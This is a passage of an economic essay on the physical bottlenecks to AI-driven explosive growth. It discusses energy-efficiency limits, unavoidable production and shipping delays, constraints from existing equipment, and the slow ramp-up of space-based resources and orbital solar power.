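MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If this applied to energy efficiency, premise 3 would be false for that decade. At the recent rate of decline, 1.3 percent a year, energy intensity would fall by 73 percent in a century. To fall that far in ten years, it would have to drop by 12.3 percent a year, and GDP could then grow by 15 percent a year while energy use rose by less than 1 percent a year.

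Energy efficiency is unlikely to improve that much faster. Much of the past improvement came from replacing old equipment and from people buying different things as they got richer, and neither depends only on research. Steel and aluminium producers also can't cut their energy use per tonne by 73 percent, because they are already too close to the thermodynamic minimum. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be fastest in fields like mathematics and computer science, and slower wherever researchers need expensive or lengthy experiments.

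Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, makes a similar distinction. A programmer can get an error message within milliseconds, while someone who orders a protein from a laboratory has to wait for people to make and ship it. A sufficiently intelligent AI might need fewer experiments, but nobody knows whether it could design something like nanotechnology correctly on the first attempt or would need years of trial and error.

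Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and which machines it controls, and estimating the time and resources needed to build it. Epoch AI could name only one public example of this approach, Binder's solar power system.

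The method has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that space travel was possible, not when it would happen, and timing is the harder part of the growth forecast.

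### Delays that thought cannot remove

Some steps take time however well people or machines plan them:

| Step | Typical time now | What better ideas could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching its rated strength | 28 days | Heat, additives and factory-made parts | Hours to days of hardening |
| Refining copper with electricity | About a week | Scheduling, so that other work continues | Time in the tank |
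| Making an advanced chip | About three months | Less waiting between steps | Hundreds of steps in sequence |
| Shipping iron ore from Brazil to China | About six weeks | Smelters closer to the mines | The voyage, wherever ore still has to travel |
| Building a large factory | About two years | Standard designs and more work in parallel | Moving and assembling the parts |
| Testing whether a new product lasts | Months to years | Simulation and tests under extra stress | Some time in real conditions |

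Most of these delays are short compared with the doubling times in the forecast. At 15 percent annual growth, the economy grows by 1.1 percent in the 28 days that concrete takes to reach its rated strength, and by 1.6 percent during a six-week voyage. Such delays would matter greatly if the economy doubled every month.

Testing could delay growth more, because a mistake in a new design may show up only after factories have made millions of copies. A fast-growing economy could avoid much of this risk by building equipment with proven designs. It could also try new designs first where failure would do little damage, such as in solar farms, and keep proven ones for bridges and nuclear power stations.

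Early growth would also be limited by the machines that already exist. McGrew points out that even an AI that could design a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, could not build a bulldozer factory without bulldozers to clear the site. The world already has bulldozers, but it would have to divide them between the new factory and everything else people wanted to build. A superintelligence could choose the best order for the work, but it could not make up for machines that had not yet been built, which is why growth in Binder's model starts slowly and then speeds up.

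### Resources from space

Space contains far more energy and metal than the Earth, so using it could enormously raise the limit on the economy's size. Epoch AI cites Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who argued from physics that humanity could, within decades, begin colonising the entire reachable universe with self-replicating probes.

An economy growing by 15 percent a year would not need this at first, because waste heat would become a serious problem on Earth only after two or three decades, and deserts could supply enough solar power until then. Metals from space might be useful sooner, but NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years to bring back 121.6 grams of material from an asteroid.

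Solar power from orbit would also start slowly. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, almost seven times the average in a sunny place on the ground. Growth of 15 percent could require about 3 TW of new power in its first year. To collect that much at 25 percent efficiency, panels would have to cover 8,800 square kilometres. Even at 100 grams per square metre, the weight of Binder's plastic film, they would weigh 880,000 tonnes. Rockets now carry a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year. If launch capacity doubled annually, it would take about eight years to reach 880,000 tonnes a year, and by then the economy would need three times as much new power each year.
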